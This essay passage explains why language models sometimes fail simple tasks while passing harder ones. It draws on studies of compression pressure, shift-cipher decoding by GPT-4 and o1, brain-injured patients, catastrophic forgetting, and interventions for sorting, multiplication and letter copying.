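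In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) applied pressure directly to a network's internal organisation. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal activity. The first network then had to do its task while keeping its activity easy to compress, which favours regular patterns over many unrelated ones.

They tested this on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with only 97 numbers. An ordinary transformer answered its training problems correctly within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 steps to solve new ones. With the added pressure, a typical transformer learned to solve new problems in about a twelfth as many steps as one without it, not counting the training of the second network. Sheppard and colleagues haven't yet shown the same benefit in a large language model, but their result makes it unlikely that a network needs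 an evolutionary history to develop well-organised foundations.

### The pressure that training does apply

The evolutionary argument starts from a pressure that models lack. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) start instead from the training pressure to predict the next word of internet text. They expected models to do better on tasks that are common in such text, and on questions whose answers are likely sentences, even when neither property affects how hard the task is.

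Shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, provide a clear test. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". Online forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and that shift is over 100 times as common in web text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, but fewer than 3% with any of the other 22 shifts.

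A person who decodes a message by counting back 13 letters can also count back 12. GPT-4 could apparently decode the common ciphers without that general skill, or at least without being able to use it when it had to answer immediately. It might have learned a separate table of 26 letter pairs for each familiar shift. This is one of the better examples of a model doing a task without the simpler skill a person would use, although decoding with a memorised table isn't more advanced than counting letters.

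The content of the message mattered as well. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that were likely sentences and 13% of those that were unlikely word sequences. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

probability of an answer given the question ∝ probability of the question given the answer × probability of the answer

Only one answer fits a cipher exactly, so the first factor would determine the answer if the model decoded every letter with certainty. With slight uncertainty, a wrong but more likely word can score higher. Suppose the model gives the correct word "chanted" a fit of 0.9 and the wrong word "changed" a fit of 0.1, while "changed" is 20 times as likely in the sentence. The products are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the model chooses "changed". GPT-4 made this substitution in a sentence about names being chanted for security reasons.

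These tests used models that are now old and asked for immediate answers. McCoy and colleagues claim that rare tasks are harder for models, not that models can't do them. They repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). o1 did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, though the rarer version took far more reasoning tokens.

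o1 still decoded likely messages better than unlikely ones, with accuracy on shift ciphers ranging from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. *CipherBank* (2025) also found that models decoded text with familiar patterns better than less structured text, which suggests that they partly relied on what the message was likely to say. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), prompts with a written decoding strategy helped most with uncommon shifts, so at least part of the difficulty was finding or applying a procedure that the models could follow.

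Evolution prepared people no better for a shift of 13 than for a shift of 12, so the evolutionary argument can't explain why models do so much better with 13. Frequency in training text can explain that difference, and it also gives a simpler reason for failures on long strings of identical letters. The evolutionary argument may still help explain why people find some perceptual tasks so easy despite having far less data than models.

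### People who lose a foundation

Even in brains shaped by evolution, an injury can damage simpler skills and spare more advanced ones. In 1982, the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described a doctor who could no longer reliably recall the answers to simple sums after a brain haemorrhage, but could still explain the operations and estimate the results. In 1995, Hittmair-Delazer, Sailer and Benke described a patient who had lost many basic arithmetic facts but still understood algebra, and could simplify an expression such as (a × b) ÷ (b × a) to 1.

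In a paired test, such a patient might pass the harder question and fail the easier one, as some models do. The patients had learned the facts at school before they learned algebra, so the facts may have been necessary for learning algebra but not for using it afterwards. A gap in an adult's skills, or in a finished model's, therefore doesn't prove that the simpler skill was missing all along. But these are individual cases, and they don't show that anyone could learn algebra without ever having learned basic sums.

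Networks can also lose skills through catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys what they learned earlier. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares evolved and gradient-trained networks that draw the same pictures, and reports that the better-organised ones are more resistant to this forgetting. Testing a language model's earlier checkpoints could show whether it never had a simple skill or lost it during later training.

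### Adding the missing pressure

If a gap persists because training puts too little pressure on a skill, increasing the pressure should close the gap. The experiments on small networks and fine-tuned models allow a rough test of this.

| Skill | Did training already require it? | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting numbers by length | Almost never | More short numbers in the training data |
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | In every example | Written steps that gradually disappeared, or a reward for tracking each column's running sum |
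| Copying one letter many times | In one string in ten | A different way of representing position |

Only sorting fits the argument well, because Zhao and colleagues' network learned to compare lengths once its training data made this useful.

Multiplication was different, because training already penalised Bai and colleagues' network for every wrong product. The network lacked guidance about the intermediate steps. The digital organisms had a similar problem when only EQU earned a reward. A large reward for the whole task didn't help them, because it gave no credit for progress on the parts.

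Even direct practice at copying wasn't enough for Wen and colleagues' fine-tuned model or for the small networks that Guo and colleagues trained. Changing how the networks represented position did help, which points to a limit in their design.

Evolution doesn't remove every such limit either. McCoy and colleagues compare the models' failures to lower back pain, which biologists have linked to a body plan that first evolved for walking on four legs. Upright walking strains the human spine every day, but natural selection could only modify the spine our ancestors already had.
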